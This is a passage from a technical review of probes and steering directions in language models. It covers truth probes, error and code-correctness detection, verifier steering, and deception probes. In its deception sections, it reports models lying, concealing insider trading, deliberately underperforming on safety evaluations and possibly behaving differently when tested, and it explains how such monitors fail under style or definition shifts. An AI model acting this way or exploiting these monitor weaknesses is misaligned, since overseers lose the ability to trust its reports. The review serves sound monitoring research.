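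The filter only catches states that are too close to the average. At a steering strength of 2, the states move away from the average again, and every protein steered for melting temperature passes despite low confidence. The researchers say that failures like the glycine chain are also outside the filter's scope. ESMFold takes about 0.2 seconds per protein, compared with 0.034 seconds for the filter, so anyone with a few thousand candidates could run ESMFold on all of them.

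Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix the steering method by testing 32 variations. One that limited the size of the edit raised the predicted melting temperature from 55.3°C to 64.1°C and left the confidence at 0.71. They found no comparable fix for solubility. The melting temperature result suggests that the damage comes partly from how the edit is applied, not only from its direction.

### Calculations, predictions and laboratory tests

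The measurements in these studies range from simple counts to the output of large networks.

| Property | Measurement used | Type | What a laboratory could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms, rings | Count from the structure | Exact | Whether anyone can make the molecule |
| Preference for oil over water | Sum of contributions from each atom | Fixed formula that estimates a physical quantity | How the substance divides between oil and water |
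| Difficulty of synthesis | Rarity of fragments plus penalties | Fixed formula based on convention | Whether chemists can make it, and at what cost |
| pKa | Trained network | Learned predictor | The measured acidity |
| Solubility and melting temperature of a protein | Trained networks | Learned predictors | Whether the protein dissolves, and when it unfolds |
| Structure of a protein | ESMFold | Learned predictor | The actual shape |

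A count of atoms is as reliable on a steered molecule as on a natural one. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same molecule, but its estimates can be less accurate for unusual structures. RDKit can therefore confirm that an edit raised cLogP, which estimates how much more readily a substance dissolves in oil than in water, but not that the real value would rise by the same amount.

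Even the ordinary error of a learned predictor can be as large as the effect under study. Wang's predictor was off by about two units on average, about the same size as the changes targeted in the tests. The original solubility predictor was right on 70.8% of a test set that was half soluble and half insoluble. It labeled 61% of the soluble proteins and about 19% of the insoluble ones as soluble. If only 100 of 1,000 generated proteins were soluble, it would label about 61 of them and about 175 insoluble ones as soluble, so about three in four proteins labeled soluble would be insoluble. This assumes that the predictor works as well on steered proteins as on the test set, and the glycine chain suggests that it doesn't.

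A second predictor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. ESMFold caught failures that the solubility predictor missed, but both use an ESM2 model, so they may make some of the same mistakes. High confidence in a protein's shape also doesn't mean that the protein dissolves or does its job, and some natural proteins work without a fixed shape. Evidence would be stronger from a predictor that used a different model and training data and wasn't used to choose the direction.

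None of these four studies made its molecules or proteins in a laboratory. A fair laboratory test of steering would also include proteins from the unsteered model, chosen with the same filter, because those had better predicted solubility. The people measuring the proteins shouldn't know which group each one came from, and proteins that fail to form should count as failures instead of being left out of the average.

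## Can they tell whether a statement or a program is correct?

A statement is correct if it agrees with the facts, and a program is correct if it does its job. Researchers can check many statements against answer keys and many programs with unit tests. Probes trained to detect either kind of correctness often separate correct outputs from incorrect ones better than chance. Attempts to correct wrong outputs by steering have mostly failed.

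### Four things a truth probe might read

A truth probe, fitted on true and false statements, can succeed by reading anything that tends to accompany truth.

| What the probe might read | Question that it answers | Case in which it differs from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Does the statement agree with the facts? | None |
| Belief | Does the model treat the statement as true? | The model has learned an error |
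| Confidence | How sure is the model? | The model is sure of a wrong answer |
| Common wording | Do people often write this? | A popular misconception |

For simple facts, all four usually agree. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and similar sentences appear many times in a model's training data. Negation separates truth from common wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", a language model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false.

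Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for their negated versions. A probe that detects likelihood rather than truth would therefore look accurate on the plain statements but do worse than guessing on the negated ones.

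### Early claims and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a neural network to predict from a language model's latent state whether a statement was true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their method. The network had three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. But changing the topic didn't change the form of the sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not".

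Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what a model knows without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Store the latent state for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" state from the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from the "No" states, so that the probe can't simply read the last word.
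3. Fit a linear probe that turns each state into a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Answering 0.5 to everything makes the first term 0 but still gives a loss of 0.25.

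Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored higher on the test set. This raises any accuracy below 50%, so 45% becomes 55%.

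They also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the latent state can contain a more accurate answer than the output, though the evidence comes from a single model.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the loss never refers to truth, so any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair can satisfy it. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, "Yes" versus "No", but the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

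Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled data and used simple statements that the models were very likely to understand. They first looked for the latent states that affect whether the model outputs "TRUE" or "FALSE". They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced one latent state at a time with the corresponding state from the same statement about Toronto, and measured how far the output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential states was over the statement's last word and full stop.

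Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to the model's hidden states at the full stop. According to the abstract, mean-difference probes generalised as well as other probes, and edits along their directions had more effect on the output. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and "x is smaller than y" statements along the opposite one. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction. They suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

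### Which statement, which layer, which question?

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested how far a truth direction carries over to other statements, layers and prompts. They fitted logistic regressions at every layer of four language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The statements included plain facts about cities, negations, pairs of facts, counts (such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany) and sums with one to three operations. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

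Probes from layer 4 onwards that were fitted on plain facts were almost perfect on new plain facts. On negated facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one.

A probe that only detected the word "not" would score 0.5 here, since every statement in the negated set contains it. The reversal makes sense if the probe detects whether the city and the country belong together, as they do in a true plain statement and a false negated one. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as a possible confound.

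The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues compared a general direction, which separates true statements from false ones whatever their form, with one that flips under negation. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction was ahead. Bürger and colleagues, who had studied only layer 12, concluded in 2024 that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues think this space reflects a stage in the model's processing.

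Even in later layers, the direction didn't work on harder statements. At layer 25, a probe fitted on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one fitted on lists of five scored 0.82 on the same task. The drop began with lists of three. With two cities, the model can check each fact without counting. In arithmetic, a probe fitted on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The study doesn't report whether the models could judge these statements correctly when asked, so some of the scores may be low because the models can't count or calculate well enough. Harder statements are also longer, and the study doesn't separate the effects of length and difficulty.

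The prompt also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the probe directions from the two settings were almost at right angles. Asking the question also helped probes transfer from arithmetic to facts. For probes fitted on one-operation sums, the average AUROC on factual statements rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Replacing the question with an unrelated phrase changed the direction less and didn't produce this improvement. Without the word "Answer", however, the directions stayed close to those from bare statements, so the question alone doesn't explain the change.

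A truth probe therefore has to be fitted on both plain and negated statements, at a layer where it handles both, and with the prompt that the check will use. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a single layer by fitting one probe per layer and averaging the scores. Its detector had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Using learned layer weights instead of equal ones changed the AUROC by at most 0.72 percentage points, so most of the gain came from using more layers.

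In 18 of those 24 combinations, the detector assessed whether a statement in the prompt was true. In the other six, it predicted whether the model's own answer would contain an error. A model can identify a false statement in its prompt and still give a false answer to a question, so success at assessing statements is weak evidence that a probe can check a generator's answers.

### Truth or belief?

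A model can also write something false on purpose or while playing a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing dishonesty probes on these answers, and many failed to flag the falsehoods. Failures were most common when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so a probe couldn't separate them by detecting the role.

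Testing whether a probe can detect what a model believes requires a model whose beliefs are known. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Probes and a classifier based on token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study selected for beliefs that appear in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

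### Detecting an error without correcting it

A probe that flags wrong answers would be more useful if steering could also fix them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can, using seven language models and 500 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They fitted logistic regressions to predict whether each model's answer was wrong, using the model's internal states just before the answer and at its first few tokens. Their baseline was the model's confidence, computed from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer.

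| Model | Correct answers | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence outperformed the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though the probe's score is the best over five token positions. The largest gap is 0.157 in the abstract but 0.101 in the detailed results. One practical advantage of the probe is that it can flag a question before the model writes anything, but its AUROC at that point was between 0.48 and 0.66.

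Roy and colleagues steered models using the mean difference between states that led to wrong answers and states that led to right ones. They added it at one layer, at the last token before the answer, with six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

It is surprising that the rate stayed at exactly zero even when the models picked their tokens at random, because that would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones without any edit. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed, how a random direction performed, or whether the same procedure could produce some easier effect. The result could mean that the direction has no influence or that the edit barely affected the output.

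*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* has more informative steering results, although its steering tries to make the model refuse to answer rather than correct a fact. The researchers asked the small language model Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000. Without steering, the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

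A probe can reach this score by detecting that invented names look unusual, rather than whether the place exists. The length of the name's input vector alone, before any layer has processed it, classified 83% of cases correctly. The researchers point out that one part of the model also separates obscure real names from common ones. But obscure names are also rarer in training text, so the probe may still be detecting how familiar a name is.

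Steering along the mean difference made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. The researchers computed a second direction from the model's output weights, which link the final latent state to each possible token. They averaged the weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". Adding this direction cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, and the model refused none of 50 real questions.

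The researchers built a third direction, for refusal, in the same way. Its cosine with the direction for cautious openings was 0.12 in this model and between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested. They interpret this as a stable gap between detecting and acting. A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs. If the weight vectors for all the words had equal length and were at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

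The researchers then turned the direction for cautious openings 15 degrees towards the one for refusal. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 questions with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on 30 with plausible ones, while the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. Steering can therefore make the model decline more often, but it is less clear that the rotation helped. In a test on 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

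### Why might a correction fail?

Roy and colleagues suggest that their result could arise because the direction accompanies errors without causing them, or because the edit was badly set. It could also be that the model doesn't have the fact, or that a single direction can't provide all the corrections that different errors need. These four explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
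|---|---|
| The direction doesn't cause errors | It does no better than a random direction at any layer, position or strength, but another direction may work |
| The edit is badly set | The same direction works at another layer, position or strength |
| The model lacks the fact | No direction produces the answer, but steering may still make the model decline |
| One direction can't provide every correction | Steering changes responses that are the same for every question, such as declining, but not answers that differ between questions |

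There are no facts to recall about invented places, so missing knowledge can't explain why the mean difference failed to make Gemma refuse. The other directions did increase refusals, which suggests that the choice of direction caused the failure. On real questions, missing knowledge probably explains many failures, especially in models that answer only a tenth of the questions correctly. It can't explain all of them, because Sadeghi and Becker's steering towards "I don't know" rarely produced the right answer even when the model could have given it.

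An experiment could separate the explanations by using only questions that the model answers correctly in some of several random attempts, which shows that it can produce the fact. It would also measure the probability of the right answer, since a weak edit may change that probability without changing the final answer. Copying the whole latent state from a run in which the prompt contains the answer would show whether an edit at that layer and position can work. If the copied state produces the right answer and the direction doesn't, the problem is the direction or its strength.

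A probe can still detect wrong answers when steering along its direction fails to correct them. Its AUROC is computed from unedited states, so the result of an edit doesn't change it. If the probe ranks wrong answers above right ones, it can still be used to select answers for a person to review. The failure does rule out that edit as a repair method at the strengths and positions tested. It also means that steering doesn't support the claim that the probe found the cause of the errors.

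### Can a probe tell whether a program works?

Unit tests make programs a good case for studying these questions. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied six diffusion language models that write code. Such a model starts with a sequence of hidden positions and fills them in over many steps, so a signal of an error could appear while the model can still change the program.

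They had each model attempt the same programming problems several times, counted an attempt as correct if it passed the unit tests, and kept only problems with both passing and failing attempts. Their probe was the difference between the mean activations of the two groups, with activations averaged over the tokens of each program. They computed the AUROC within each problem and averaged it over problems, so detecting which problems were hard couldn't raise the probe's score.

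The best layer's AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the six models. To test whether the probes relied on style, the researchers made small changes to working programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". The probe on DiffuCoder-7B separated the changed programs that still passed their tests from those that failed, with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. The signal therefore reflects more than visible style, but it is weaker when the programs differ by a single small edit.

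As with TriviaQA, the model's confidence worked about as well as the probe. On DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and a measure of the model's certainty about each token scored 0.838. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model for code, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and the researchers chose the best layer using the same attempts they scored the probe on, which favours the probe.

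They then steered DiffuCoder and ran the new programs. Without steering, 43.3% of programs passed. Steering in ten random directions gave an average of 42.9%. Pushing towards the passing group lowered the rate to 38.8%, and pushing towards the failing group lowered it to 29.8%.

A second experiment on 30 tasks also tested edits to only the positions the model had not yet filled in, and a direction trained to make eight correct reference programs more likely.

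| Edit | Programs that passed | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Towards passing, all positions | 14 | 24 |
| Towards failing, all positions | 5 | 16 |
| Towards passing, unfilled positions | 15 | 25 |
| Towards failing, unfilled positions | 10 | 21 |
| Random direction, added | 15 | 22 |
| Random direction, subtracted | 14 | 24 |
| Trained direction, added | 5 | 9 |
| Trained direction, subtracted | 15 | 27 |

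The push towards failure did far more damage than random pushes of the same size, so the model responds to this direction in particular. But the number of programs that compiled and the number that passed both fell by ten, so the edit may mostly produce code that doesn't compile rather than valid programs with logical errors. The trained direction did even more damage when added, possibly because eight programs are too few to learn from.

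Miglani and colleagues suggest that the label "wrong" is too general to guide a program's repair. One failing program may need a different boundary condition and another a different algorithm, but both get the same label. The results fit this explanation, since a single direction can break many programs in the same way, but each would need a different fix. They also mention that later layers might undo the helpful part of an edit, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

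A probe could help check code when nobody has written tests, or help stop a poor attempt early. To stop attempts early, it must be accurate on unfinished programs, but the DiffuCoder comparison between the probe and confidence used states from the last step.

### Steering a verifier towards strict or lenient judgements

Steering has worked better on models that judge reasoning than on models that have to produce the right answer. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied verifiers, language models that check a mathematical solution step by step. The verifier writes a paragraph about each step, then names the first wrong step or accepts the whole solution. Many are too lenient and accept flawed solutions.

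The researchers suspected that a verifier leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes the paragraph. They therefore took its latent state at the line break just before each paragraph and computed two mean differences:

- **Strict direction.** They used flawed solutions that the verifier caught in some attempts and missed in others. The direction is the average state before a correct rejection minus the average before a wrong acceptance.
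- **Lenient direction.** They used correct solutions. The direction is the average state before a correct acceptance minus the average before a wrong rejection.

Adding a direction at every line break changed how Qwen3-8B judged solutions to a set of mathematics problems. At the best settings, the strict direction cut wrong acceptances by 33.3%, and the lenient one cut wrong rejections by 56.5%. In one example, the model had accepted a solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. Strict steering made it check this sum, which it could already do, and it got the right result, x + 59.

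Applying the strict direction to every solution makes the verifier reject more correct solutions as well as more incorrect ones. The researchers' method, VerifySteer, therefore uses a probe to estimate whether a solution is correct before the verifier starts writing. VerifySteer adds the strict direction if the probe predicts an error and the lenient direction if it predicts a correct solution. It makes no edit when the probe's estimate is uncertain, or at line breaks where the latent state already points in the intended direction. The probe is a small neural network, so its success doesn't show that correctness is linearly decodable.

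The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct solutions that the verifier accepts and the percentage of flawed solutions in which it finds the first wrong step. The table compares VerifySteer with a prompt alone and with a majority vote over several attempts. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify are benchmarks of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error.

| Verifier and benchmark | Prompt alone | Majority vote | VerifySteer |
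|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 25.1 | 26.0 (4 attempts) | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 69.9 | 72.2 (4 attempts) | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, Hard2Verify | 29.1 | 31.2 (8 attempts) | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 41.5 | 42.7 (8 attempts) | 51.1 |

The votes needed about four to seven times as much computation as VerifySteer. FARE-20B, a model already fine-tuned for this work, gained the most. It found the first error in 37.3% of flawed solutions, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81.0% of correct ones, up from 76.2%. The rise in both figures suggests that the probe supplied information about correctness that the verifier had not been using in its verdicts, since making the verifier uniformly stricter would be expected to raise the first figure and lower the second.

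The steered verifiers still miss most errors in the hardest solutions. On Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B with VerifySteer found the first wrong step in only 21.5% of flawed solutions and rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. If this verifier accepts a difficult proof, that is therefore only weak evidence that the proof is sound.

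## What happens when a check meets data unlike its training data?

Distribution shift caused the earlier failures of misuse probes on long inputs and of truth probes on negated statements. A good score on "new data" can be misleading, because the new data may differ from the training data in only one respect.

| What changes | Fitted on | Used on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Statements about cities | Sums | The probe learned the vocabulary of one subject |
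| Style | Neutral answers | Slang or verse | The probe learned a tone of voice |
| Length | Answers of a few words | Summaries | The signal sits in a few tokens, and averaging dilutes it |
| Author | Sentences that researchers put in the model's mouth | The model's own answers | The model's states differ when it chooses the words |
| Definition of the label | "The model had instructions to lie" | "The answer is false" | The two labels disagree on many examples |
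| Frequency | A property that half the examples have | A property that one output in a hundred has | Most alarms are false |

Most tests change several aspects of the data at once. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) came close to changing only the topic. They trained sycophancy probes on replies to a professor who states a belief about a subject such as a city or a company, then tested them using the same template with arithmetic as the subject. The best probe's AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.879.

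Their probes for high-stakes conversations were tested on a much bigger change in data. The training examples were single messages written by a language model, and the test examples were real conversations with several turns. All five probes lost between 0.20 and 0.28 AUROC, and the best one scored 0.774. Topic, style, length and author all changed, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

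### Uncertainty probes and long answers

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is reliable. They tested each kind of probe under five conditions, mostly with 1,800 training examples:

1. Examples from the test dataset itself.
2. A mix of other datasets, some from the same task and some from a different one.
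3. One other dataset from the same task.
4. Several datasets from a different task.
5. One dataset from a different task.

The tasks were question answering and summarisation. Three test datasets have short answers (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA). The other three have long ones: PubMedQA, which contains questions about medical research, and two sets of news summaries.

To score a probe, the researchers discard answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and average the correctness of the remaining answers over the whole process. They then compare the result with a random order and a perfect one:

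ratio = (probe − random) / (perfect − random)

If the random order gives 0.60, the perfect order 0.80 and the probe's order 0.70, the ratio is 0.5. A probe that orders answers no better than chance scores about 0. The correctness values come from AlignScore, a network that estimates how well an answer agrees factually with a reference answer.

The table shows the results on Llama-3.1-8B for the most robust probe overall, a small neural network that reads the middle layer. The baseline is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. It needs no training, so its score is the same in every row.

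| Training data | Short answers, probe | Short answers, baseline | Long answers, probe | Long answers, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

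On short answers, the probe beat the baseline only when its training data came from the same dataset as the test data. Of the eleven trained methods, only one beat the baseline after a shift, and only in one condition, by 0.59 to 0.57. On long answers, no method scored above 0.12 after any shift on either of the two models.

Linear probes did well when the researchers fitted and tested them on the same dataset, so the states still contain information about correctness in these cases. But the relationship between the states and correctness changes between datasets, so weights that fit one dataset are wrong for another.

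The labels may also account for part of the failure on long answers. When a language model judged correctness in place of AlignScore, the same probe scored between 0.08 and 0.14 after a shift. In a smaller experiment on PubMedQA without a shift, a probe tested with AlignScore scored 0.39 when trained on AlignScore's labels and −0.08 when trained on the judge's. The two measures evidently disagree about which long answers are correct. The long answers also come from medicine and news, so the study can't separate the effect of length from those of task and subject.

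Some design choices matter much more when a probe meets data unlike its training data. Reading the middle layer instead of the last raised the ratio, averaged over two models, from 0.52 to 0.58 when the training data came from the same dataset, and from −0.05 to 0.25 when they came from a different task. Averaging over all the answer's tokens did about as well as using only the last token when the training data came from the same dataset (0.58 against 0.57), but much better when they came from a different task (0.25 against 0.09). More complex probes were no more robust, although linear probes could be less robust than the small neural network, depending on the training method.

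Stacey and colleagues also built a combined method that relies less on the probe as an answer's latent state gets further from the training data. For short answers far from that data, it scored the same as the baseline, so its benefit comes from detecting when to stop using the probe. It didn't help with long answers, where the baseline was no better than chance.

### What do deception probes detect?

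A deception probe is supposed to detect when a model is trying to mislead someone. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an influential set of these probes in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it as the model's answer under two system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). One tells the model to pretend to be honest, the other to pretend to be deceptive.
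3. Record the latent states over the answer, leaving out the last five tokens, so that the statement could still turn out true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression to tell which instruction the model received.

The answer is worded identically in both versions, so the probe can't rely on its wording. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached AUROCs above 0.96 in tests of behaviors such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. But they also raised false alarms on honest answers, and later work found that they often flagged fiction and role-play.

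**A change of style.** In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) fitted similar probes on four sizes of the language model Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Kumar told the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the probes distinguished the two cases with AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model, where the probe was no better than guessing in any style.

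Kumar next added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on the unseen styles.

| Model | Neutral training, first test | Neutral training, second test | Style-varied training, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the 27B probe collapsed entirely because its training data was too narrow. The middle column contradicts this, because most of the recovery happened before any style-varied training. Kumar attributes the 27B model's difference between the two tests to the change from layer 27 to layer 34. If that is right, the layer change produced most of the recovery, and the varied styles added about 0.06 AUROC. That gain is still useful, particularly for sarcasm, where the AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932.

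The same study gives a reason to doubt that these probes detect lies. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to deceive. The probes separated these examples from honest ones as well as they separated actual lies, so they seem to detect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. They could help find models that have been given such instructions, but they can't show whether a particular answer is a lie.

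Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using Apollo's method, then tested them on two datasets that define deception differently.

In AI Liar, deception depends on the context. Each of its 27 scenarios has an honest and a deceptive version that differ only in the system prompt. For example, the answer "I haven't seen the report" is a lie if the system prompt contains the report and honest if it doesn't. In Roleplaying, deception depends on the content of the answer. The model plays a character with a reason to lie, such as a salesman selling a car that has been in a crash. The system prompt and question stay the same, and the answer either admits or denies the crash.

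The best probe scored 0.992 on AI Liar, but none scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar is easier because it defines deception by context, as the training data do. A probe that picks up the influence of the system prompt can do well on both. On Roleplaying, that influence is the same for the honest and the deceptive answer, so the probe has to respond to what the answer says.

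But the definition of deception can't be the whole explanation, because Apollo's probe had the same kind of training data and scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is a plausible reason for the gap, but they didn't test a larger model. The near-perfect score on AI Liar is also less certain than the Roleplaying result, because it comes from only 54 examples, compared with 742 for Roleplaying.

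Kumar found an even larger failure when the definition changed. On the 27B model, a probe fitted on deliberately false answers scored 0.147 on MASK, a dataset in which the model's answer contradicts what it seems to believe.

Natarajan and colleagues propose using a separate probe for each kind of deception instead of looking for a universal detector. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different system prompts, training facts, layers and choices of tokens. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the training facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. The result for system prompts was almost the same on Llama-3.3-70B. The small effect of the layer may not carry over to other studies, because the Gemma experiment compared only three layers.

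Researchers wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 probes for each dataset, chosen on the test results | 0.797 |

The 0.797 overestimates performance in use, because the highest of 16 scores is partly luck. To check how much, the researchers chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new test examples for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat Apollo's prompts on 12 of the 16. Matching a probe to a threat therefore seems to help, but it requires knowing the threat in advance.

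Even a matched probe may not be good enough. On MASK questions about known facts, the best one raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about faults in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the answer, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied, but the probe for overt lies classified it correctly.

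Probes fitted on part of a test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The information is therefore available to a linear probe, but fitting a probe on the training prompts doesn't recover it. Natarajan and colleagues trained on inserted facts and tested on answers the model wrote itself, so the change of author may have contributed. A model that notices it is being tested may also behave differently in use, which would be a further change from the test data.

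### Rare properties and false alarms

A probe's alarms are less reliable when the property it detects is rare, as we saw earlier with the hallucination probe. Suppose a probe catches 90% of bad outputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. Among 1,000 outputs, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how many outputs are bad.

| Bad outputs | Bad outputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
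|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 50 | 2% |

The general formula is

share of right alarms = rc / [rc + (1 − r)f]

where r is the share of outputs that are bad, c is the share of bad outputs caught, and f is the false-alarm rate. Datasets for deception probes are usually half honest and half deceptive. On such a dataset, this probe would be right in 95% of its alarms.

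If 1% of outputs are bad, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.9% before half the alarms are right. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but the check then usually misses more bad outputs. Estimating such low rates takes many ordinary outputs, and 200 honest test examples are far too few to distinguish 0.5% from 1%.

A low share of correct alarms matters less if a more expensive check follows. With 10 bad outputs in 1,000, the probe sends about 59 to the second check, which doesn't have to run on the other 941. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, 77% of its alarms are correct, and it catches 8 of the 10 bad outputs. If the same role-play misleads both checks, the benefit is much smaller.

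### How steering varies across prompts

Steering can fail on individual prompts even when they resemble the training data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested mean-difference steering directions in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. It used 250 questions to find each direction and 500 others to test it.

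Braun measured the gap between the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and its score for the other answer. The effect of steering is the change in that gap. If steering raises the gap from 1 to 3 on one question and lowers it from 1 to 0.5 on another, the average effect is +0.75, even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on the second question. Braun therefore also measured the share of questions on which this happened.

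Two properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably.

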